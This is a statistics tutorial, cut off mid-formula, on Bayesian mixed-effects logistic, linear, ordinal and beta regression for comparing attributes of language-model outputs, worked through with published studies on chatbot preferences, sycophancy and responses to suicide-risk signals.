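# Bayesian mixed-effects regression for comparing attributes of language-model outputs: credible intervals, Bayes factors and evidence thresholds

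## Turning language-model outputs into data, and the study used as an example

Bayesian mixed-effects regression is a statistical method for estimating how an outcome depends on several conditions when the observations come in groups. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to find out whether one model, prompt or training method produces more of some attribute than another. An attribute is any property of a response that someone can mark as present or absent, or score, such as refusal, toxicity or compassion. A regression is a formula that predicts the outcome by adding up the contributions of the conditions. A mixed-effects regression includes the contributions of both the conditions under study and the particular prompts, users or models in the sample. A Bayesian analysis expresses its result as a probability distribution over the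 possible sizes of an effect.

A typical question is whether model A gives more toxic answers than model B. Suppose a researcher sends the same 100 prompts to both models, five times each, and collects 1,000 responses. Of the 500 answers from each model, 30 of A's are toxic and 20 of B's, or 6 percent and 4 percent. If every answer were an independent trial, and all rates had seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that A's true rate is higher would be about 92 percent. But the answers are not independent, because ten of them share each prompt, and a few provocative prompts may account for most of the toxic ones. A prompt that provokes both models equally has little effect on the comparison, but one that provokes only model A can add five toxic answers to A's count because of a single quirk. The 92 percent could therefore be too high or too low, and the researcher can find out only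 by recording which model and prompt produced each answer.

### From responses to rows

The data for such an analysis form a table with one row for each judgement. Here are some invented rows for a single prompt:

| Prompt | Model | Run | Judge | Toxicity, as the judge recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A | 1 | human rater | present (1) |
| 17 | A | 1 | language model | 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 |
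| 17 | A | 1 | classifier | probability 0.71 |
| 17 | A | 2 | classifier | probability 0.08 |
| 17 | B | 1 | classifier | probability 0.12 |

The run column is there because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an insult on one run and a polite answer on the next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a web-search agent 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agent answered 17 correctly on a single run, but after many runs, the most probable number of questions it could answer correctly more than 90 percent of the time was 6. One run cannot distinguish a question the agent gets right 60 percent of the time from one it gets right 99 percent of the time, because the agent will probably answer both correctly.

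The judge is the person, classifier or language model that assigns the attribute. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce judge bias, treats each score as the sum of an average for the model, deviations for the scenario, the generation and the judge, and leftover noise. These parts correspond closely to the columns above. If a strict judge rates model A, a mild one rates model B, and the researcher drops the judge column, the analysis will show a difference between the models even if there is none.

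The attribute can take three forms, as the invented rows show. The simplest is a binary label. Kher and colleagues mainly use these, assigning 1 if the output is toxic or if the system refuses, and 0 otherwise. Binary labels are easy to count, but a mildly rude answer and a vicious one both get a 1.

A graded score keeps differences that a yes-or-no label loses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) recorded sycophancy, which they define as inappropriate agreement with the user, in both forms. A language-model judge sorted each response into one of seven types, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), and the same assessment flagged responses that failed to challenge a claim in need of correction. Two responses can both go unflagged and still be three points apart on the scale. However, the distance from 0 to 1 may not equal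 the distance from 5 to 6, and the scores also depend on the scale the judge uses. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten language models rate the same sentences on four different scales and converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. The judges rated toxicity too high on the scale from −3 to 3, which the researchers think is probably because a zero in the middle reads as "neutral".

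The third form is a probability from a classifier, a program trained to recognise the attribute. Researchers have usually measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that returns a number between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. According to the service's documentation, which a user quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.71 means a 71 percent probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, not that the text is 71 percent toxic. Even this reading overstates what the score measures. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half of the comments were toxic, and concludes that a score does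 not match the prevalence of toxicity, its severity or the level of agreement among annotators. Many researchers also convert the score to a yes or no by picking a threshold, often without reporting which one. Two studies of "toxicity" may therefore have counted different things, even if the classifier made no errors.

### The attribute as outcome and as predictor

In a regression, the outcome is the quantity to explain, and the predictors are the quantities that may explain it. An attribute can be either one, and the two uses are easy to confuse because write-ups describe them in nearly the same words. If toxicity is the outcome and the model is a predictor, the coefficient describes how much more often model A's answers are toxic than model B's. If a human choice is the outcome and toxicity is a predictor, the coefficient describes whether people tend to pick the more toxic answer. Neither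 result implies the other. For example, a model may often flatter its users even if they don't like it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared proportions to study sycophancy in both human preferences and model behavior. For human preferences, they took three datasets of people's choices between responses and checked how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, it was more agreeable 10.6 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. These gaps measure what people prefer, not how often models flatter them. To study what makes models agree when they should not, the team put a profile of the user directly before the question. Across 14 models,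 this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) contains an early regression with attributes as predictors. Sharma, Tong and colleagues turned each human comparison of two responses into 23 features, such as "A is more truthful" or "A is less empathetic", and used a Bayesian logistic regression to predict from these features which response the person had preferred. The regression was right for 71.3 percent of held-out comparisons. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right for about 72 percent. The regression therefore predicted people's choices from named features almost as well as a far larger model did from the full text.

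### Probability, odds and log-odds

Logistic regression models outcomes that are either present or absent. It adds its terms on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 percent corresponds to odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while lower probabilities give negative log-odds and higher ones give positive log-odds.

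The regression uses log-odds because adding effects directly to probabilities can produce impossible values. If a change in the prompt always raised the probability of a refusal by 20 percentage points, a prompt that already drew refusals 90 percent of the time would end up at 110 percent. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but a probability of 90 percent to only 96 percent.

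In the example with two models, A's rate of 6 percent gives odds of 0.064 and log-odds of −2.75, and B's rate of 4 percent gives odds of 0.042 and log-odds of −3.18. The difference in log-odds is 0.43. Exponentiating it gives about 1.53, so A's odds of a toxic answer are 1.53 times B's. This is close to the ratio of the two rates, 1.5, only because toxic answers are rare here. For rates of 80 and 60 percent, the odds are 4 and 1.5, a ratio of 2.67, although the first rate is only a third higher than the second. Readers who mistake a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities will therefore overestimate many effects.

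### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher considers plausible about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of that quantity. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the probability distribution of the quantity given the data.

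Suppose a model refuses 6 of 20 requests and its true refusal rate, p, is unknown. The probability of exactly 6 refusals is 19 percent if p is 0.3 and under 4 percent if p is 0.5, so the data favour 0.3 over 0.5 by a factor of about five. Any other values of p can be compared in the same way, using the likelihood, which is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)¹⁴. A flat prior treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and can be written as the Beta distribution Beta(1, 1). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this prior for small tests of language models. Updating a Beta prior only requires adding the number of refusals to the first parameter and the number of answers to the second, so 6 refusals and 14 answers give Beta(7, 15).

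The mean of this posterior is 7/22, or 32 percent. It is slightly above the raw 30 percent because the flat prior has the same effect as adding one refusal and one answer to the data. The middle 95 percent of the posterior, which is a 95 percent credible interval, runs from about 15 to 52 percent. The interval is wide because there are only 20 responses. If the researcher collects 20 more and sees 9 refusals, the old posterior becomes the new prior and the result is Beta(16, 26), with a mean of 38 percent. Analyzing all 40 responses at once would give the same posterior.

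Kher and colleagues note that if the judge itself varies from one occasion to the next, the estimate of p describes the whole evaluation pipeline, model and judge together.

A regression has several unknown coefficients in place of the single unknown p, and their posterior usually can't be calculated with a formula as simple as counting. Software therefore draws thousands of sets of coefficients from the posterior. The share of draws in which, say, model A's coefficient is positive estimates the posterior probability that it is positive.

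Some of these coefficients are fixed effects and others are random effects. A fixed effect is a coefficient that all groups share, for a condition of direct interest, such as model A versus model B. A random effect is a deviation for one group, such as a single prompt or user. The analysis treats these deviations as draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread. The same column of the table can be treated as fixed or random. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, treats the models as random if the conclusion should hold for competent models in general, and as fixed if the researcher cares about those specific ones.

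### The PRISM preference study

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) examines what people like in chatbot answers and includes all of these elements. Its tables are detailed enough that readers can recompute many of the figures.

The data came from an earlier project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 English-speaking people through an online platform in November and December 2023 and had them talk to 21 language models. Each participant could hold six conversations: two on any topic, two related to their values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing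 the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, with ties broken at random. The organisers instructed the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that people would not give answers higher scores just for being longer. Because these are short answers from 2023 models, today's systems may well draw different reactions.

Kyrychenko and colleagues used 7,960 of the 8,011 conversations in this collection, all in English and by 1,394 people from 74 countries. They scored the first user message and the models' responses with Perspective API, which gave a classifier probability for toxicity and for seven "bridging attributes" that Jigsaw connects with constructive discussion: affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal story, reasoning and respect. The definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings. Curiosity, for instance, means trying to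 clarify something or ask a follow-up question. Reasoning and nuance correlated at around 0.9, too high for a regression to separate their effects, so the team multiplied the two into a single predictor. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of the service, after which nobody will be able to repeat the scoring with the same instrument.

The study consists of four analyses, and the attributes change places between them:

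| Analysis | Outcome | Predictors | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | whether a response got the highest score among its two to four options | attributes of the response | logistic |
| 1b | logarithm of the response's score | attributes of the response | linear |
| 2 | logarithm of the response's score | attributes of the response in combination with traits of the user | linear |
| 3 | one attribute of the response | attributes of the user's message | linear |

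Analyses 1a and 1b both concern preference, but 1a counts a one-point win the same as a sixty-point win, while 1b keeps the size of the score. They can therefore give different results. Across all conversations, the coefficient for toxicity was positive in 1a and negative in 1b. The team fitted each analysis once to all the data and once to each type of conversation.

In analysis 2, the researchers compared users by age (under or over 45), gender (male or not), ethnicity (white or not) and whether they gave a rating above or below 50 out of 100 to the statement that an AI model should reflect their own values or cultural perspectives. In analysis 3, they used the attributes as the outcome to test whether a compassionate or toxic message from the user was associated with a compassionate or toxic reply. The preference regressions included random effects for the user, for the conversation within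 that user's set and for the language model.

For each coefficient, the team stated a direction, such as "reasoning and nuance above zero", and computed what they call a Bayes factor (BF). Their tables contain 134 of these one-sided tests. They set the cut-off for significance at a BF of 100 and called results above it "definitive" or "extreme" evidence for the hypothesis. An asterisk marks each BF above 100, and a dagger marks those between 10 and 100. According to the table notes, they calculated the BF as an evidence ratio, which concerns only the direction of an effect.

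Kyrychenko and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on March 5, 2025.

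## The logistic and linear regressions

Analysis 1a of the PRISM preference study is a logistic regression, and the other three analyses are linear. Both add up effects in the same way but on different scales, so their coefficients mean different things.

### The logistic regression

Let y be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. With two language models to compare and several responses to each prompt, the regression is:

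y ~ Bernoulli(p), with logit(p) = β₀ + β₁x + u

The first part means that y is 1 with probability p. In the second part, logit means log-odds, and x is 1 if model A wrote the response and 0 if model B did. The intercept β₀ is therefore the log-odds for model B, and the fixed effect β₁ is the amount that model A adds. The random effect u is the prompt's deviation, which is positive if the prompt provokes the attribute more than usual. The regression assumes that these deviations are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Each additional condition adds another βx term, and each additional kind of group, such as users, adds another deviation.

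The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts log-odds to a probability. In the toxicity example, β₀ is −3.18 and β₁ is 0.43, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53. For a typical prompt, with u = 0, model B's answer is toxic 4 percent of the time and model A's 6 percent. For a provocative prompt, with u = 2.33, the rates are 30 and 40 percent. The odds ratio is the same for both prompts, but model A's toxicity rate is 2 percentage points higher on the first and 10 points higher on the second, so readers can't work out the difference in rates from the odds ratio alone.

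Gallis and Turner (2019) write in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* that even researchers and policymakers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. The resulting overestimate can become substantial once incidence reaches about 10 percent, according to Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*. One remedy is to report probabilities, or their ratio, alongside the coefficient. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. The study fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, used it to simulate successes and failures for every participant and task, and calculated the ratio of the two groups' success rates from the simulations.

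### Responses to signals of suicide risk

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) used the regression with an attribute as the outcome. They tested OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of five fictional clients, they wrote seven statements, one for each of seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors, and put them in random order. Forty-three therapists and trainees reworded the statements and sent them to the model, judging each reply before sending the next statement. They collected 829 replies.

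For every reply, the therapists marked five codes as present or absent: whether it named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support in general, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited the person to keep talking. The team fitted one regression per code:

logit(p) = β₀ + β(risk factor) + γ × (turn number) + s + t

Here s is the statement's deviation and t is the therapist's. Hopelessness is the reference category, so its effect is zero and the other six risk factors have coefficients relative to it. The turn number is measured in standard deviations from its average, and one standard deviation is about two turns. The team used maximum likelihood, which finds the single best-fitting set of values, rather than a Bayesian method. A Bayesian version would add priors to the same equation.

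These are some of the estimates for three of the codes:

| | Names the risk | Gives a specific resource | Invites further talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (hopelessness, average turn) | 0.57 | −1.99 | −2.23 |
| Past self-injury without suicidal intent | 1.82 | 3.07 | −1.47 |
| Past suicide attempt | −0.94 | 3.69 | −0.32 |
| Turn number | 0.48 | −0.29 | −0.61 |
| Variance between therapists | 1.99 | 0.65 | 2.01 |
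| Variance between statements | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The other two codes were present in almost every reply, which makes their estimates unstable.

When a client expresses hopelessness on the first turn, the log-odds that the model names the risk are the intercept of 0.57 plus the effect of the turn number. The first turn is about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so that effect is −1.5 × 0.48, or −0.72. The sum is −0.15, which corresponds to a probability of 46 percent. For past self-injury, adding 1.82 gives 1.67, or about 84 percent. Judd and colleagues report 85 percent, and the difference is due to rounding.

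The exponential of 1.82 is 6.17, so the odds that the model acknowledges self-injury are about 6.2 times the odds that it acknowledges hopelessness. The paper describes the model as 6.2 times as likely to acknowledge self-injury, but the probability is only about 1.8 times as high. The same error is more obvious for specific resources, which the paper describes as 40 times more likely after a past suicide attempt than after hopelessness. On an average turn, the probability after hopelessness is 12 percent, and 40 times that would be 480 percent. The regression gives about 85 percent after a past attempt, which is seven times as high.

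The main finding is that invitations to keep talking become less likely over the turns (p < 0.01). When the statement is about past self-injury, their probability falls from 5 percent on the first turn to 0.8 percent on the seventh. The difference between self-injury and hopelessness is less certain (p ≈ 0.08), although its coefficient is larger. Since each turn disclosed one more risk factor, the regression cannot separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of more disclosures. Because each therapist both wrote the prompts and judged the replies, the large variance between therapists may reflect how they wrote, how they judged, or both.

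### The typical prompt and the average over prompts

These probabilities apply when both deviations are zero, that is, to a typical statement and a typical therapist. They can differ widely from the averages over all statements and therapists. For example, in a regression with an intercept of −2 and a standard deviation of 2 between prompts, a typical prompt produces the attribute about 12 percent of the time, but the average over all prompts is about 22.5 percent.

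In a logistic regression, the probability for a typical prompt can differ from the average probability across prompts. If three prompts have log-odds of −4, −2 and 0, the average is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 11.9 percent. But their probabilities are 1.8, 11.9 and 50 percent, which average 21 percent. The highest is 38 points above the middle one, while the lowest can be at most 12 points below it, because probabilities can't be negative. Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern (2016), in *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, attribute this difference to the curvature of the function that converts log-odds to probabilities. Linear regression has no such curvature, so the deviations cancel and the typical value is also the average.

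The exact average requires a numerical integral. Shortcuts that shrink the log-odds toward zero by a constant factor are only approximate, as Gory and colleagues point out. A common one gives 21.5 percent here. With posterior draws, the calculation is simple enough to do without a shortcut. For each draw, the researcher simulates many prompt deviations using that draw's standard deviation, converts each to a probability and takes the mean. The means from all the draws form the posterior of the average rate.

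The gap also affects comparisons. Suppose a second language model adds 1 to the log-odds on every prompt, an odds ratio of 2.72. The typical probability rises from 12 to 27 percent, and the average from 22.5 to 35 percent. The odds ratio between the two averages is only about 1.9. A mixed-effects regression and a comparison of overall rates can therefore give different odds ratios from the same data, and both can be correct. The regression's odds ratio describes how changing the model affects a given prompt, while the other describes how it affects the overall rate. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* makes the same distinction for patients grouped by hospital, where researchers had set the random effects to zero to predict average risks.

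Judd and colleagues also left the deviations out of the calculation, and they wanted the rate for any response, regardless of the statement or therapist. For invitations, the two variances add up to 2.66, a standard deviation of 1.63. Averaging over the deviations raises the first-turn figure for hopelessness from 20 to about 28 percent. The figures without the deviations also look low against the raw data. The therapists found an invitation in 14 percent of all replies, but the typical probability for hopelessness, which drew the most invitations of the seven risk factors, is only about 11 percent when averaged over the seven turns.

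The distinction hardly matters if the groups are similar. *Mixed-effects logistic regression*, a chapter from a linguistics course at McGill University, works through an experiment on whether speakers shift the stress in a sentence. The intercept of −1.13 means that an average participant shifts the stress in an average sentence 24 percent of the time. The standard deviation between participants is 0.41, which puts 95 percent of them between 12 and 42 percent. Averaging over that spread raises the estimate only to about 25 percent.

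### Predictors that move in small steps

In the examples so far, x was either 0 or 1, but in the PRISM preference study the attributes are predictors and x is a classifier's output between 0 and 1. The coefficient still describes a one-unit change in x, from a response that certainly lacks the attribute to one that certainly has it. Few pairs of responses differ that much, so Kyrychenko and colleagues also give the effect of a 0.1 step, which they call a 10 percent increase.

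Their conversion of coefficients to percentage changes in the odds is wrong. For reasoning and nuance in analysis 1a, β is 1.036. They calculate e^1.036 − 1, which is 1.818, and divide it by ten to get an 18.18 percent rise in the odds of the highest score for each 0.1-unit increase. But effects on the odds multiply, so ten such increases would multiply the odds by 5.3, while the coefficient implies a factor of 2.8 for the whole unit. The correct formula divides the coefficient by ten before exponentiating. This gives e^(0.1 × 1.036) − 1, or 10.9 percent, and ten increases of that size multiply the odds by 2.8.

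The coefficients in analysis 1b went through the same formula. There the outcome is the logarithm of the score, so the exponential of a coefficient multiplies the score itself and not any odds. For reasoning and nuance, β is 1.217, which the paper converts to a 23.77 percent higher score. The correct figure is 12.9 percent. The table compares some of the published percentages with the correct ones, for all conversations unless stated otherwise:

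| Attribute | Effect on | β | Published, per 0.1 | Correct, per 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | odds of highest score | 1.036 | +18.18% | +10.9% |
| Reasoning and nuance, controversial topics | odds of highest score | 1.453 | +32.76% | +15.6% |
| Toxicity | odds of highest score | 0.729 | +10.73% | +7.6% |
| Reasoning and nuance | score | 1.217 | +23.77% | +12.9% |
| Compassion | score | 0.176 | +1.92% | +1.8% |
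| Toxicity | score | −0.659 | −4.83% | −6.4% |

The error exaggerates increases and understates decreases. It is negligible for small coefficients but grows quickly as they get larger, so it also distorts comparisons. In the published figures, reasoning and nuance have 2.8 times as much effect in controversial conversations as in unguided ones (32.76 against 11.51 percent). The correct ratio is about 2 (15.6 against 8.0 percent). The error does not affect the coefficients or the directions of the effects.

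The corrected 10.9 percent is an increase in odds, so its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. A 25 percent chance of getting the highest score would rise to 27 percent, and a 50 percent chance would rise to 52.6 percent. The 0.1 step in the predictor is also larger than it sounds, because the predictor is the product of two probabilities. If reasoning and nuance both start at 0.5, their product is 0.25, and both have to rise to about 0.59 for it to reach 0.35.

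### Choosing one response out of several

Analysis 1a has a more basic problem. The regression treats each response as a separate trial that can succeed or fail regardless of the others. But barring ties, exactly one response in each conversation gets the highest score, so one response's success means the others fail.

This has two consequences. First, the regression overcounts the data. When a user scores two responses, the second outcome is always the opposite of the first and adds no information, yet the regression counts both. With four responses, the overcounting is milder but still present. Second, the regression ignores the scores of the competing responses. A response with a reasoning score of 0.6 should usually beat rivals at 0.2 and lose to rivals at 0.9, but the fixed effects give it the same probability of winning in both cases. The random effect for the conversation can do little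 to correct this, because it is meant to capture conversations with unusually many or few successes, and every conversation has exactly one.

A conditional logit, also called a conditional choice model, takes the whole set of responses as the unit. Each response i gets a total ηᵢ = β₁xᵢ + β₂zᵢ + … from its attributes, and the probability that it wins is its share of the exponentials:

P(i wins) = e^(ηᵢ) / (e^(η₁) + e^(η₂) + … + e^(ηₙ))

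These probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1.036, the value from analysis 1a, the response at 0.6 has a 34 percent chance against three rivals at 0.2 and a 20 percent chance against three at 0.9. A conditional logit fitted to the same data would probably give a different β. Anything that is the same for all the responses in a set, such as the topic or the user's general generosity, multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels out. With two responses, the formula reduces to an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between their attributes. The regression by Sharma and colleagues on features such as "A is more truthful" has this form.

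Members of the team that collected the PRISM data later used a conditional logit themselves. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original participants back after two years to compare four versions of a language model: the unmodified base model, one given a description of the user in its prompt, one trained on the pooled PRISM preferences, and one trained on the same data in a way that also learned each user's individual tastes. Participants wrote an opening message, saw all four answers without knowing which was which, and picked their favourite.

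The odds ratios relative to the base model were 1.46 for the individually trained version, 1.31 for the one trained on pooled data and 0.80 for the prompted one. The formula converts these to expected shares of wins by dividing each by their sum, 4.57, which includes 1 for the base model. The individually trained version should therefore win 32 percent of the time, and it won 31.8 percent of the trials without technical errors. The formula gives 29 percent for the pooled-data version, 22 percent for the base model and 18 percent for the prompted version, and the observed shares were 28.5, 22.0 and 17.7 percent.

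In a conditional logit, exponentiating the difference between two options gives the ratio of their chances of winning in the same set. The individually trained version can therefore be described as 1.46 times as likely to win as the base model, though this interpretation would be wrong for an ordinary logistic regression.

Participants also ranked the four versions after longer conversations. A conditional logit uses only the top rank, while a rank-ordered logit treats the full ranking as a series of choices: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. For the individually trained version, the odds ratio was 1.70 from the top ranks and 1.40 from the full rankings, and both analyses put the four versions in the same order. Kirk and colleagues used an ordinary mixed-effects logistic regression to compare different ways of writing the user description.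 This was reasonable because each set of answers contained only one prompted version and so contributed only one row.

It is unclear how much a conditional logit would change the results of analysis 1a. Kyrychenko and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone could refit the model. Until someone does, the coefficients are best read as rough indications of which attributes winning responses tend to have.

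### The linear regression

For a score, the regression adds effects directly to the outcome:

y = β₀ + β₁x + u + ε

The new term ε is the residual, the part of the score that the conditions and group deviations don't account for. A standard linear regression assumes that residuals are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, and that an effect adds the same number of points at every level of the scale. The coefficient is already in points, so if β₁ is 5, condition x adds five points.

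Kirk and colleagues used this form for ratings from 0 to 100, with a deviation for each participant. The individually trained version scored 5.78 points above the base model, the version trained on pooled data scored 4.33 points above it, and the prompted version scored 3.61 points below it. The difference between the two trained versions was significant in the ratings (p = 0.035) but not in the choice of a top-ranked version (p = 0.31), presumably because a rating records how much better an answer is.

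An average difference of 5.78 points is small next to the variation between single ratings. The standard deviation is about 12 points for the participants' deviations and about 22 for the residuals. When the same person rates two versions, their deviation cancels, but both residuals remain, and the difference between the residuals has a standard deviation of about 31. The individually trained version should therefore get the higher rating only 57 percent of the time. The team's separate analysis of the rankings gave 59 percent.

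With several predictors, each coefficient describes the effect of one while the others are held constant. To find out why people preferred the trained versions, the team had a language model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits, then used the scores and length to predict the ratings. Each additional point was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher for specificity, 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking, while opinionatedness made no difference. The team included length because longer answers tend to score higher on the first three traits. Without it, part of the preference for longer answers would have shown up as a preference for sycophancy. Unmeasured differences between the answers can distort the coefficients in the same way.

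### What a logarithm does to low scores

Analyses 1b and 2 use the natural logarithm of the score, so effects multiply the score instead of adding to it. The logarithm also stretches the bottom of the scale, so the step from 1 to 10 counts as much as the step from 10 to 100. If a user leaves the slider at 1 for one bad answer and at 3 for another, the difference on the log scale is as large as that between 33 and 99. Because the slider showed no numbers, the user may not have intended any difference.

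The log transformation can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose two users both give answer A a 50, while one gives answer B a 10 and the other gives it a 95. B has the higher mean, 52.5 against 50, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 31 for B and 50 for A. A few very low scores can therefore strongly affect a coefficient in analysis 1b, which may be partly why the toxicity coefficient has opposite signs in analyses 1a and 1b. Fitting the regression to the raw scores as well would show how much the results depend on the transformation.

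Taking logarithms makes sense for quantities that grow by percentages and have no upper limit, such as incomes or the length of a response. PRISM scores stop at 100, but a regression on their logarithms can predict higher values. A predicted score of 90 would rise to 101.6 after a 0.1 increase in reasoning and nuance, and a predicted score of 50 would rise to 169 after a full-unit increase.

Analysis 3 has a similar problem. Its outcomes are classifier probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, and the coefficient linking compassion in the user's message to compassion in the reply is 1.084. The description of the method leaves it slightly unclear whether the outcome was the untransformed probability. If it was, a one-unit increase in the user's compassion raises the predicted outcome by more than the full range of possible values. The estimate may still describe the middle of the data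 well, but it cannot hold across the whole range.

### Ordinal and beta regression

Two other regressions respect the limits of a scale. The cumulative logit, a form of ordinal regression, suits ratings with a few ordered levels. It assumes a continuous opinion behind each rating and a set of thresholds that cut it into levels. The probability of a rating at or below level k is:

P(y ≤ k) = logit⁻¹(τₖ − η), with η = β₁x + u

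Here logit⁻¹ converts log-odds to probability, and τₖ is the threshold between level k and the next. The thresholds are estimated from the data and do not have to be evenly spaced, so the distance from level 1 to 2 can differ from the distance from 4 to 5.

Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1.5. The table shows the percentage of ratings at each level for four values of η:

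| η | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 15 | 23 | 32 | 18 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 35 | 38 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 82 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 92 | 4.9 |

An effect of 1 raises the mean by about 0.65 points if η starts at 0, but by only 0.15 if η starts at 3, because most ratings are already at the top. A linear regression that estimated the effect from the first pair of rows would predict a mean of 5.4 for the last row.

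A single coefficient multiplies the odds of a rating above each threshold by the same amount, here 2.72. This proportional-odds assumption fails when one language model gets both more 1s and more 5s than another. The coefficient may then be close to zero even though the two distributions of ratings are very different.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports such a regression well. Raters scored how well labels written by a language model or by people fitted certain concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5. A Bayesian cumulative logit, with deviations for rater, concept, label and scoring context, gave an odds ratio of 2.38 in favour of the language model. The paper also gives the shares of labels rated 4 or 5, which were 79 percent for the language model and 63 percent for people. A reader who saw only the odds ratio might imagine a much wider gap.

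Ordinal regression can also help with small samples. Kher and colleagues describe a close relative, the ordinal probit, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. Because a single underlying value determines the probabilities of all the levels, one rating of 5 raises the estimated probability of a 4. A method that estimated each level separately could not use that rating as evidence about 4s.

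The benefits of ordinal regression depend on using the original ratings. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared answers from three language models with those of therapists. Its outcome was the rating of the model's answer minus the rating of the human answer, from −4 to 4. Subtraction treats the difference between 5 and 4 as equal to the difference between 2 and 1, which brings back the assumption of even spacing that ordinal regression does not make. Using the original ratings as the outcome, with the source of the answer as a predictor, would avoid this problem.

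A slider with 100 positions would need 99 thresholds, many with hardly any data around them. Beta regression is more practical here. After rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, it treats them as draws from a beta distribution with mean μ and adds up the effects on the logit of that mean:

y ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ), with logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x + u

An effect of 1 raises a mean score of 50 to 73 but a mean of 90 only to 96. The parameter φ sets how tightly the scores cluster around the mean. For a given φ, the spread narrows near the ends of the scale, as it must when scores are bounded. If φ is 20, the standard deviation is 11 points around a mean of 50 and 6.5 around a mean of 90. *Longitudinal beta regression models for analyzing health-related quality of life scores* compares beta regression with linear mixed-effects regression on data from repeated health questionnaires and describes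 it as promising.

Beta regression cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1. For the PRISM slider, subtracting 0.5 from each score and dividing by 100 would avoid them, since the results run from 0.005 to 0.995. If many users choose the ends of the scale, an extended version that gives the end points their own probabilities is better. Because the effects act on a logit, the result for a typical user again differs from the average over users.

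A linear regression on the raw scores is often good enough when most ratings fall in the middle of the scale, and its coefficients are the easiest to explain. In the PRISM-X experiment, the linear regression ranked the four versions in the same order as the choice models did. The alternatives are more useful when scores cluster at one end of the scale, as toxicity scores usually do near zero.

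## Random effects for prompts, users and models

These regressions give each prompt its own deviation from the average because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Suppose a researcher sends 50 prompts to one model, 20 times each, and the model refuses in 300 of the 1,000 answers. If it refused 15 of the prompts every time and never refused the other 35, the last 19 runs would only repeat the first, and the researcher would in effect have 50 observations. In practice, the effective number of observations is usually between 50 and 1,000.

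### Repeated runs and the effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, in this case prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same refusal rate and 1 if the model treats each prompt the same way on every run. It also equals the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. If a single answer has variance s² and a prompt has m answers, the variance of their mean is:

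(s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

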